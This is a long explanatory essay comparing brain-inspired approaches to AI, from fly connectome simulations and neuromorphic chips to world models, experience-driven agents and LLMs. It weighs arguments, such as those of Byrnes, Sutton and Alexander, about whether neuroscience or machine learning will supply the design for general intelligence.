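For the mouse, researchers have mapped about one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of the brain. MICrONS Explorer, the project's website, lists 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that the team had also recorded about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. This combination is rare, and it lets researchers check a simulation against activity from the same animal. A map of the whole mouse brain is much further off. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites an earlier estimate of up to 17 years, $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human corrections, but argues that recent advances have made the task more realistic.

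### Simulated flies

The simplest way to simulate a fly brain from its connectome is to treat all its neurons as identical. In a model published in 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave each neuron a voltage that rises with excitatory input, falls with inhibitory input and otherwise leaks back to its resting level. The neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant used throughout the brain.

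Suppose each synapse raises the voltage by 0.275 millivolts and the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest. A spike arriving through 30 synapses adds 8.25 millivolts, so the receiving neuron fires. A spike arriving through 20 synapses adds only 5.5 millivolts, which leaks away unless more input comes soon. This crude model correctly predicted which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis to feed when it tastes sugar.

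The company Eon Systems attracted wide attention in March 2026 with a video of a simulated fly that walked to food, cleaned itself and ate. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team combined Shiu's model with an existing simulated body. A few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain controlled speed, turning and grooming. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turned those commands into leg movements. The simulated visual system was active but had little effect on what the fly did.

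*The digital sphinx*, a response from neuroscientists at the University of Washington, shows how misleading lifelike movement can be. The team connected the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though the wiring came from an animal without legs. A reviewer asked the team to replace the worm's wiring with a random network to test whether the wiring contributed anything. Another reviewer pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so their circuits might supply a useful rhythm for walking.

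Similar problems affect the demonstrations that spread online after the male fly map came out, including a fly brain that appeared to play the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Some trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and that controller could have learned the task without the connectome.

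In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used no training. They ran the BANC map with Shiu's settings and linked it to a body with two fixed rules. Their simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources behind obstacles. When they shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections, the fly reached 18%. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the fly reached 2%.

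This is weaker evidence that the wiring produces navigation than it appears, because the fixed rules produced much of the behaviour. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the system and found that a hand-written rule steered the fly. The network supplied one number, the balance between the neurons that favour approaching an odour and those that favour avoiding it. The two results are compatible, because shuffling the wiring could distort that number and so stop the fly from reaching food, even if the wiring could not steer the fly by itself.

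Muñoz Arias also ran both the male and female maps in simulated bodies. Without engineered controllers, the simulated flies extended the proboscis to sugar and resisted a push on a leg joint. The leg reflex persisted in nearly every test that replaced the simulated muscles with motors or other devices. But the flies could not stay upright, coordinate their six legs to walk, or fly stably.

Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented a more detailed model at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026. According to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), they linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons. When the team prompted the simulated fly to turn, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns like those in living flies.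 Activating these neurons while it walked made it turn. This similarity in neural activity is better evidence for the model than realistic walking, which even the worm's wiring could produce.

Builders can also use the fly's wiring as a starting point for machine learning. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses it as the architecture of a controller that learns to move a simulated body. The controller copies the brain's layout but is not meant to emulate the brain.

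### What a wiring map leaves out

Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells and synapses but reveal little about the molecules in them. A map made this way can show which neuron releases noradrenaline but not which receptors its neighbours have, so we can't tell from it whether the chemical will excite or quieten them. Noradrenaline also spreads beyond the synapses on the map. Its level changes with hunger, stress or sleep, and the map can't show those changes because it records dead tissue at a single moment.

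Learning rules are missing for a similar reason. A rule describes how a synapse changes, but one image shows only its current size. Hebb's rule and a rule that also requires dopamine could produce a synapse of the same size.

Minnick and colleagues ran into both problems. Software had predicted from the images that a large neuron in the fly's smell system releases an excitatory chemical, but it releases an inhibitory one. In the simulation, 68% of the cells that store odour memories responded to an odour, compared with 5–10% in a real fly. The team had to reduce the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength before the activity looked normal. To make the simulated fly learn, they added a rule that dopamine weakens certain synapses, which they took from experiments on real flies, not from the map. The simulated fly then turned away from an odour it had previously approached.

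Some of the missing information may come from expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see synapses and labelled molecules. More recordings from living animals would also help. Both matter more for mammals than for flies. Mineault notes that fly brains vary little between animals and that much of their function comes from wiring, while the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. An emulation without learning rules might therefore reproduce much of what a fly does, but it would leave out learning, which is one of the main things a cortex does.

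### Spiking networks and brain-inspired chips

Builders of spiking networks copy how neurons communicate but not the wiring of any particular brain. Each unit sends a spike when its input reaches a threshold, like the neurons in Shiu's model. Neuromorphic chips, which engineers design for these networks, store weights next to the circuits that use them, whereas an ordinary chip uses much of its energy moving weights between memory and processor.

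Builders are drawn to spiking networks mainly because they can use less energy. Connecting 1,000 ordinary units to 1,000 others takes a million multiplications per step. If only 1% of the sending units spike, a spiking network needs 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 additions. The saving depends on the hardware, since ordinary AI chips handle such scattered calculations poorly.

Spikes make training harder. Suppose a unit's input is 0.9 and its threshold is 1. Raising one weight slightly lifts the input to 0.91, but the unit still doesn't fire, so the loss stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and backpropagation can't adjust the weight. The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient, which replaces the threshold with a smooth curve during the backward pass.

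Patel and colleagues distinguish chips that run a network trained elsewhere, such as IBM's TrueNorth, from chips that can learn on the chip, such as Intel's Loihi. Loihi can use local rules that strengthen a synapse if its input arrives just before the receiving unit fires and weaken it if the input arrives just after. These rules are closer to biology than surrogate gradients are, but nobody has used them to train a network that rivals the leading LLMs.

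In 2024 Intel built Hala Point, a neuromorphic machine with 1.15 billion artificial neurons that uses at most 2,600 watts. In 2025 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, one of the most ambitious attempts at a spiking language model. Its smaller version has 7 billion weights and performs about as well as comparable open models. But the team ran it on conventional chips and adapted it from an ordinary pretrained model, so most of its knowledge came from standard training. Neuromorphic chips are useful mainly where power is scarce, as in sensors and small robots.

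### Cortical columns and active inference

The cortex looks much the same throughout, and some neuroscientists think it consists of many copies of one circuit, the cortical column. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company Numenta, argues that each column learns complete models of objects by tracking where its sensor is on them. The Thousand Brains Project, a nonprofit that grew out of Numenta, has built a system called Monty on this principle.

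Each of Monty's modules receives input from one small moving sensor and stores what it detects at each location on an object. The modules then vote on what the object is. If one has detected a curved side that could belong to a mug or a bowl, and another has detected a handle that could belong to a mug or a jug, only the mug fits both. Monty learns by storing new associations, much as Hebb proposed, and doesn't use backpropagation. In tests published in 2025, it learned to recognise 77 simulated household objects and judge their orientation from little experience, and could learn new objects without forgetting the old ones. Nobody has shown that the method extends to language or abstract reasoning.

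In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) also starts from the cortex but copies how groups of neurons represent information. He treats each idea as a small set of active neurons. With 20 active out of 2,000, there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible sets, and two random sets share only 0.2 neurons on average, so the system rarely confuses them. The system learns by switching connections on rather than adjusting weights. Overmann presents this as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he tests classification on handwritten digits, which many much older methods classify well.

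Some builders base AI agents on active inference, a theory of what brains do. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that an animal acts to make its observations match what it expects and prefers. An agent built on this theory scores each possible action by how desirable its likely outcome is and how much the agent would learn from taking it.

Suppose a diner values a familiar restaurant at 0.5 and expects a new one to be worth 0.2. The new restaurant is equally likely to be one of two kinds, and a single visit would reveal which, providing ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information. Adding this to the expected value gives the new restaurant a score of 0.89, so the diner tries it. If it disappoints, there is nothing left to learn and the diner goes back to the old one. An agent that scores options this way explores where it is uncertain, unlike the learner described earlier, whose inverse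 temperature, β, makes it explore at random.

The company VERSES used the theory in AXIOM, a 2025 system that plays simple video games. AXIOM starts with the assumption that a scene consists of objects that move and collide, then adds objects and rules to its model as it plays. It learned ten games within 10,000 steps each and did at least as well as two strong deep-learning systems given the same experience. However, VERSES designed the games, whose plain shapes suit AXIOM's built-in assumption. The result is good evidence for starting with knowledge of objects, but it doesn't show that active inference was responsible for AXIOM's performance.

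### The ingredients of Byrnes's brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a system that works by the same principles as the human brain without copying any person's wiring. It would have a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. Many of its ingredients already exist in AI.

| Ingredient | Present in current AI? |
|---|---|
| Algorithms that learn by adjusting connections | Yes, in almost all systems |
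| Concepts represented by patterns across many units | Yes, in almost all systems |
| Learning by predicting the next input | Yes, in LLM pretraining |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, in LLMs and game-playing agents |
| Explicit planning | In some systems, including chess programs |
| Thoughts that combine immediate actions, predictions and flexible plans in one world model | Disputed |
| Learning that continues throughout use | In a few systems, with limits |
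| Many inborn teaching signals, with thought assessors that learn to predict them | No |

Byrnes once listed the combined thoughts as mostly absent from popular AI. He withdrew the passage after a reader asked whether LLM agents that plan in writing already have them. He still believes something similar is missing but says it would take work to identify exactly what. His main claim is that nobody has invented the full design, including how the parts connect. There is therefore no working system to test, and builders have the least to copy for the steering subsystem.

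### Joint-embedding world models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants machines to learn how the world works mostly by watching it, as infants seem to. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a compressed description of what comes next. Predicting every pixel of a video would waste computation on details such as the movement of individual leaves.

An encoder turns each piece of video into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses the list for one part to guess the list for another. Suppose each list contains only one number. If the encoder gives 2 for the present and 5 for the next moment, and the predictor guesses 4, the squared error is 1. Training lowers that error, but the error can trivially reach zero if the encoder gives 0 for everything. Builders call this collapse. They can prevent it by taking the targets from a second copy of the encoder that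 changes only slowly, or by adding a penalty that forces the numbers to vary between videos.

In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then added less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms to teach it what actions do. To move an object, the robot encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements, and begins the one that should end closest to the goal. It then looks again and plans again. According to Meta, the robot could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65–80% of the time. This is model-based planning, which many neuroscientists think people also do, though the network still learns by backpropagation.

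LeCun's wider 2022 plan resembles Byrnes's theory. It includes fixed drives that work like pain or hunger, and a critic that learns to predict them, much like a thought assessor. V-JEPA 2 had no such drives, since people gave it its goals. LeCun has since left Meta and started AMI Labs. Transformer reports that the company had raised over $1 billion by mid-2026 and had no plans for revenue.

Other companies are building world models that generate pictures. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that an agent can explore, but only for a few minutes and with simple actions. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. The best training material would be first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is so scarce that some startups pay people to film themselves cooking and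 doing laundry.

It is unclear whether LLMs need a separate world model. A small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal picture of the board and used it to choose moves. But transformers trained on New York driving directions gave nearly perfect directions even though their internal picture of the city included impossible routes.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

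David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, copies the way animals learn by trial and error. He left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised over $1 billion in April 2026 and has no product yet. He wants to build a superhuman learner that never imitates human data.

His best evidence is AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. For each position, its network estimated the chance of winning and identified promising moves. A search then explored those moves and usually found better ones. Training taught the network to predict the search's choices and the game's final result, so the next search started from better estimates. In a match of 1,000 chess games, AlphaZero beat the leading program Stockfish 155 times and lost 6.

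AlphaZero played about 44 million practice games of chess, so its success does not suggest that learning from experience takes little data. It also had the exact rules of the game, which let it practise at computer speed, and a clear result at the end of each game. Ineffable Intelligence will have to find substitutes for the rules and the clear result in tasks such as running a laboratory, where experiments are slow and people may disagree about what counts as success.

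Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed's company, Oak Lab, places more emphasis on learning throughout life. Its name refers to Sutton's design, OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An OaK agent notices features of its experience, such as a door being open, and sets itself the task of bringing each one about. For each task, it learns a way of behaving, called an option, and a model of what that behavior usually leads to. It can then plan in large steps, such as "open the door", rather than single movements. Oak Lab intends to combine this with continual backpropagation and a separate learning rate for every weight.

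In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders base their approach on what they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge will always be approximate, and the agent must keep adjusting to wherever it is. They therefore reject training on human-made simulations. Their interviewer objected that self-driving car companies have trained this way successfully. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator whenever it failed to match real roads, and that an agent should learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. Those manual corrections are a real burden, but a company with enough engineers may be willing to accept it.

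The founders aim to build a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. That leaves 20 trillionths of a joule per weight each second. Fetching a weight from the memory of a current AI chip takes more energy than that, so the machine would have to use only a small share of its weights at a time or store them where it does the calculations, as a neuromorphic chip does.

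### Flapping Airplanes

The startup Flapping Airplanes takes the brain as proof that a machine could learn from far less data, but it isn't trying to copy the brain's mechanisms. Its founders say the name describes what they want to build, something between a bird and an airliner. The company raised $180 million from investors including Google's venture arm, and The Decoder reports that it is considering new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent. Core Automation, founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, wants to build models that need 100 times less data and learn continuously.

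This approach lets builders use methods that no brain could, such as averaging many separately trained networks. It also gives them less guidance, since knowing that something is possible doesn't narrow down how to do it. Flapping Airplanes is still focused on research, so there is no design to compare with the others.

### LLMs and the record of human output

LLM developers copy the text that human brains produce. Text records people's conclusions and often some of the steps that led to them, as in a worked solution or a commented program, but it leaves out most of the perception, feeling and practice behind them. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, a model that learns to reproduce such text is a simulation, because it can match what people write without working as their brains do.

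Reinforcement learning makes models depend less on this template. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model and rewarded it for correct answers, without first showing it examples of human reasoning. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on a difficult mathematics competition, and it began to write longer solutions and check its own work. Its starting knowledge came from the human record, but the program that checked its answers determined which methods training reinforced. Pretraining on machine-generated text reduces the dependence further.

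This is the only template here that has produced widely used general-purpose AI. LLMs can complete many long, complicated tasks without supervision, and Transformer attributes much of their recent progress in reasoning, coding and using computers to training on checkable tasks.

The table compares the templates on the four parts of a learning system.

| Template | Architecture | Learning rule | Training signals | Data |
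|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain emulation | One animal's wiring | Usually none, or one added by hand | Usually none | Brain images and recordings |
| Spiking networks | Units that send pulses | Surrogate gradients or local rules | Chosen for each task | Chosen for each task |
| Cortical columns (Monty) | Many similar modules that vote | Storage of new associations | What each sensor detects, with object labels | Readings from moving sensors |
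| Active inference (AXIOM) | A growing model of objects | Updating of probabilities | Prediction errors and preferred outcomes | The agent's own play |
| Brain-like AGI | Learning and steering subsystems | The brain's rules, still partly unknown | Prediction errors and many inborn signals | A lifetime of experience |
| Joint-embedding world models | Encoder, predictor and planner | Backpropagation | Errors in predicted descriptions | Video and some robot recordings |
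| Agents that learn from experience | A network, often with a world model | Reinforcement learning, continual in Oak Lab's plan | Reward | Results of the agent's own actions |
| Flapping Airplanes | Undecided | Possibly a replacement for gradient descent | New loss functions | Far less than LLMs use |
| LLMs | Transformer | Backpropagation, during training only | Next-token errors, human preferences and checkers | Human text, machine-generated text and the model's own attempts |

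## Will neuroscience or machine learning supply the design for general intelligence?

Machine learning is more likely than neuroscience to supply the design for AGI, an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. It has produced all the general-purpose AI built so far, and in 2026 its systems passed several limits that critics had predicted. But people still learn from less experience, keep learning for life, and are often better at judging the quality of a piece of work. It is unclear whether machine learning can close these gaps without arriving at algorithms similar to the brain's.

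### The only working example

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) argues that there are a vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine, but probably very few that work. The brain is the only proof that any design works, so it is a sensible place to look. The team, all from DeepMind, wanted to copy the brain's algorithms but not its physical mechanisms. They also thought engineers could use neuroscience to decide when to persist with a method. If it performs poorly in a machine but turns out to be central to the brain, more work on it will probably produce good results.

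Hassabis and colleagues listed abilities that people had and AI mostly lacked, including an intuitive grasp of objects and space, learning a new concept from a few examples, applying knowledge in an unfamiliar setting, and planning by imagining what might happen. In one test, people can see a single example of an unfamiliar written character and then pick out other examples of it.

In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador, Escola and 25 colleagues, including Marblestone and LeCun, put more weight on what people share with other animals. They argue that abstract thought is a recent addition to much older skills of perception and movement. If so, most of the work of building AGI would be matching animals' abilities, and the step from there to human intelligence would be much smaller. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal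 passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Builders would start with worms and flies and work up to primates.

They also cite the brain's energy efficiency. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. A brain running on 20 watts would need about 5,700 years to use that much.

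The brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but not that copying the brain is the easiest way to build it. The argument was also stronger in 2017, before machines could hold a conversation on almost any subject. And progress has not followed the order that Zador and colleagues proposed, since AI systems have proved research-level theorems before any robot could move and behave like a squirrel. Abstract thought may have needed a foundation of physical skill when it evolved, but machines can evidently learn much of it from text written by people who already had that foundation. Learning from text doesn't help a robot climb a tree, so the case for studying animals is still good where the goal is physical skill.

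### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson*, based on 70 years of AI research, that general methods able to use more computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who think only about the computers they have try to improve a program by building in what they know about the task. This works at first, but then progress slows, and a simpler method with far more computation overtakes theirs.

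Sutton's examples come from four fields. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn their own features replaced methods that relied on features designed by people.

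In all of these cases, methods that relied on human knowledge about a task lost. Sutton wants builders to put in only "meta-methods" that can discover such knowledge, and a learning rule copied from the cortex would be such a method. The lesson therefore doesn't count against copying how the brain learns. It is a better argument against building in hundreds of inborn signals for particular purposes, although those signals would direct learning rather than replace it. One of Sutton's winning methods, convolution, came from the visual cortex.

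LLMs only partly fit Sutton's lesson. They succeeded by using enormous amounts of computation, as he would predict. But he ends by asking for agents that can discover things as people do, instead of agents that contain what people have already discovered, and pretraining on human text gives a model many human discoveries. If the pattern holds, systems that learn from their own experience will overtake LLMs. David Silver, a former student of Sutton's, is betting on this at Ineffable Intelligence. LLMs already learn partly from their own experience through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so the change may be gradual.

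### Birds, aeroplanes and surface likeness

People who see no need to copy the brain often point out that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. In *Failure by Analogy* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, uses the example more carefully. He notes that the Wright brothers looked at birds but used the way wings push air downwards to calculate whether their machine would fly. Their calculation would have been just as good if no bird had ever existed. Builders of flapping machines had only a resemblance to rely on. He compares this reasoning to an alchemist's hope that lead with a yellow glaze will turn into gold.

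Yudkowsky thought enthusiasts for neural networks were making the same mistake. They expected intelligence from networks because brains also consist of many simple units working in parallel. But an earthworm's brain does too, and neurons may just be the material that evolution had available.

Neural networks became the basis of nearly all advanced AI, and some critics say this proved Yudkowsky wrong. His defenders reply that he was attacking a bad reason for confidence in neural networks, not predicting that they would fail. They are right that resemblance to the brain was never enough, since GPT-4's network would have acquired no general abilities if OpenAI had trained it only on chess. But Yudkowsky's standard was too strict, because the builders of LLMs had nothing like the Wright brothers' calculation. They had measured how the loss fell as models grew, and they kept going without a theory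 of why the larger models would be able to reason.

One reader of the essay objected that an accurate enough simulation of a bird would fly in simulated air, so an accurate enough simulation of a brain should think. Another accepted this but doubted that anyone had ever reproduced a useful biological function by copying neurons without understanding the circuit. Shiu's fly model has since made some progress towards this by predicting, largely from a wiring map, which neurons are involved in feeding.

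Aeroplanes have wings, so the comparison doesn't show that copying is useless. A designer has to work out which features of the brain are worth copying, like wings, and which are not, like flapping. Convolution was worth copying, because engineers could explain why sharing weights helps and measure the benefit. The fast and slow modules of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model were more like flapping, since an ordinary transformer did nearly as well.

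### The brain as a yardstick

A designer who copies nothing from the brain can still use it to estimate how much computing power AGI needs. Joseph Carlsmith tried to do this for the funder Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than 30 experts. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications) per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain at any cognitive task, given the right software. Carlsmith puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP per second is needed at under 10%.

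The method he trusts most counts the signals between cells:

1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes therefore arrive at synapses every second.
2. Modelling the effect of each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
3. Modelling how 10¹¹ neurons decide whether to fire takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, which gives the same range.
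4. Learning probably fits within that range too, and slower chemical signals add little.

The calculation assumes that processes inside a cell matter only if they change the signals the cell sends, and that fairly simple models can reproduce those signals. If imitating each neuron takes a deep network, as the modelling work on pyramidal neurons suggested, the total could reach about 10²¹.

Carlsmith also scaled up estimates for the retina to the whole brain, and the wide range of results shows how uncertain these figures are. An old estimate of 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Newer networks that predict the retina's output use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

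Carlsmith compares estimating how much computing power would match the brain to finding out whether you have enough bricks for a bridge by studying the only bridge you know. You might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether fewer would do, or how to build the bridge. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea that intelligence is bound to emerge from any computer as powerful as a brain. Carlsmith doesn't make that mistake, since he says that creating the right software may be very hard.

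At the estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a human brain does about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP in its first 18 years (5.7 × 10⁸ seconds). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 900 times as much. If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, Grok 4's training still used about nine times as much computation as those 18 years, but at 10²¹ it used less than a thousandth as much. Unless the true figure is near the top of Carlsmith's range, developers already have enough computing power to train a learner as efficient as a child, and what they lack is the algorithm, the inborn starting point or the right kind of experience.

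Brain-based estimates have been less useful for predicting dates. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used them in a 2020 forecast that put AGI around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing how much scaling would achieve, but says the date no longer seems plausible. Most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

### Byrnes's case against LLMs

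Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that LLMs will never reach AGI, whatever training or supporting software developers add. For example, he said they can't write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Groups of people do this without help from any other kind of intelligence.

His argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain's design has to fit in a small genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.
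2. The same design later produced farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. It must therefore contain a fairly simple, general method for working things out, which Byrnes thinks is the learning algorithm of the cortex.
3. LLMs don't have this method. They get most of their ability by imitating human text, which brings quick results but has a natural ceiling at what people already know.
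4. Developers make up for this with more computation and a great deal of engineering for particular tasks. To produce an AI that can run a restaurant, they might collect records from many restaurant owners or build a simulated restaurant. A person would learn on the job.
5. The brain proves that a better algorithm exists, and researchers are looking for it, so sooner or later someone will find it.

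He supports the third step with the example of children in Nicaragua who created a sign language with its own grammar when they had none to copy. An LLM that had never trained on language would not invent one.

Byrnes thinks the new algorithm could train from scratch on something like one gaming chip, with a thousandth of the computation that LLM training used in 2022. He expects that once the algorithm was clearly relevant to AGI, it would need at most 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He compares this to AlphaZero, which was hard to get to the level of a skilled player but then needed little extra work to go far beyond it. When pressed for a date, he says 5 to 25 years, though it could be less or more.

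Byrnes argues for a brain-like design, but he expects it to come from AI researchers who experiment with small models, not from neuroscience. Neuroscience would matter more afterwards, when builders could search some 100,000 existing papers for the details.

The argument from the genome is weaker than it looks. A program that trains a language model fits in well under a megabyte, while the genome can hold up to 750 megabytes, so a design could fit in the genome and still contain a lot of complicated, evolved detail.

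### Replies to Byrnes

Some of Byrnes's readers think he is wrong about where the missing part is. They say the cortex and a transformer both seem to build a large predictive model of the world, so the main thing LLMs lack might be everything beneath the cortex. AGI could then be an LLM with additions. Beren Millidge, a coauthor of the work on prospective configuration, has written that machine learning has already found many of the cortex's secrets. Another reader noted that several rival designs perform about as well as transformers, which suggests that most progress comes from scale. It could equally mean that all these designs share a limitation.

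Others doubt that the brain's method is simple. They find it odd to argue for something simpler than an LLM by pointing to the brain, which they consider messier. Byrnes's defenders answer that a short learning rule can produce a very complicated result, as backpropagation does.

His hardware estimate is hard to accept. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes, and a top gaming card of 2025 holds 32 gigabytes. One card could replace a brain only if most of those synapses were redundant or unnecessary for intelligence.

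The company example may also set too high a standard, since most people couldn't build a billion-dollar business and most work for someone who assigns their tasks. Byrnes can reply that he is comparing groups of AIs with groups of people, since people collectively manage without outside help. A more practical objection is that if AI systems can do the engineering that produces a restaurant-running AI, it may not matter that no single model learned on the job. Byrnes answers that the necessary data is often slow or expensive to collect, and sometimes doesn't exist. He is probably right about many jobs, but his argument is about cost and speed, and doesn't show that LLMs can never do them.

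Readers also asked why nobody has found the algorithm after decades of neuroscience. Byrnes compared the search to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859 despite a $1 million prize. He said a problem can stay open that long and still have an elegant solution. He expected LLMs to help with the search only as ordinary research tools, like a search engine. That prediction is harder to believe after AI's results in mathematics in 2026.

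### How far away is a new paradigm?

Scott Alexander disagrees with people who conclude that AGI must be far off if LLMs can't become AGI. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. In its usual form, if the last breakthrough was t years ago, the chance that the next comes within x years is x/(t + x).

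The transformer appeared nine years ago. If the chance of an equally important advance within x years is x/(9 + x), it is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. The same calculation for an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, gives a 50% chance within 16 years and about 25% within five. The new design might also spread faster than the transformer did, because developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the large data centres now exist.

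The result depends on how much of today's technology the new design keeps. Alexander assumes it will keep deep learning. If the brain's algorithm differs so much that builders must abandon backpropagation, the two designs might share only the multilayer network, which he dates to 1967. The same formula then gives a 25% chance within about 20 years. The argument also assumes that one breakthrough will be enough. It is a good answer to anyone who is sure AGI is remote, but too rough to serve as a forecast.

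Alexander adds that if LLMs stop improving, companies will try the alternatives and progress will resume from where LLMs left off. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, drawing on Byrnes, objects that further training can't turn an imitator into a system that keeps learning, because such a system needs a suitable architecture from the start. If so, a new design would reuse the data centres but not the trained weights, and might have to relearn much of what LLMs have learned.

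Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. Transformer quotes him as saying that existing techniques might scale to AGI with some innovation, and that there is roughly a 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing.

### What LLMs could and could not do by late 2026

Progress in mathematics has been the hardest evidence for sceptics to explain. In 2025 one of Byrnes's readers, who works a lot with mathematics, complained that OpenAI's model o3 failed more than 95% of the time when asked to prove anything difficult. By February 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with AI. In May, according to The Decoder, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős made in 1946. In September OpenAI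 published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

These results contradict the claim that LLMs can't go beyond existing human knowledge. Yuan Cao, who runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that an LLM is like a net that always has holes, however densely you weave it. He wants to combine LLMs with explicit concepts and rules so that they can produce new ideas. The Erdős result is hard to reconcile with his view. The Navier–Stokes solution is less clear evidence of originality, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

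Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a program can check a proof. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Quanta Magazine that companies increasingly see the combination of machine learning and mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. But success in mathematics may not carry over to tasks such as writing a business plan, which no program can check in the same way.

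ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to everyday learning. It puts an agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the agent must work out the goal and the rules by acting. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with preserved reasoning.

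The gap between the two setups suggests that preserved reasoning can partly serve as memory, at least for the length of a game. After GPT-6 Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived but did not define the term. ARC Prize warns that a perfect score on its test does not prove AGI.

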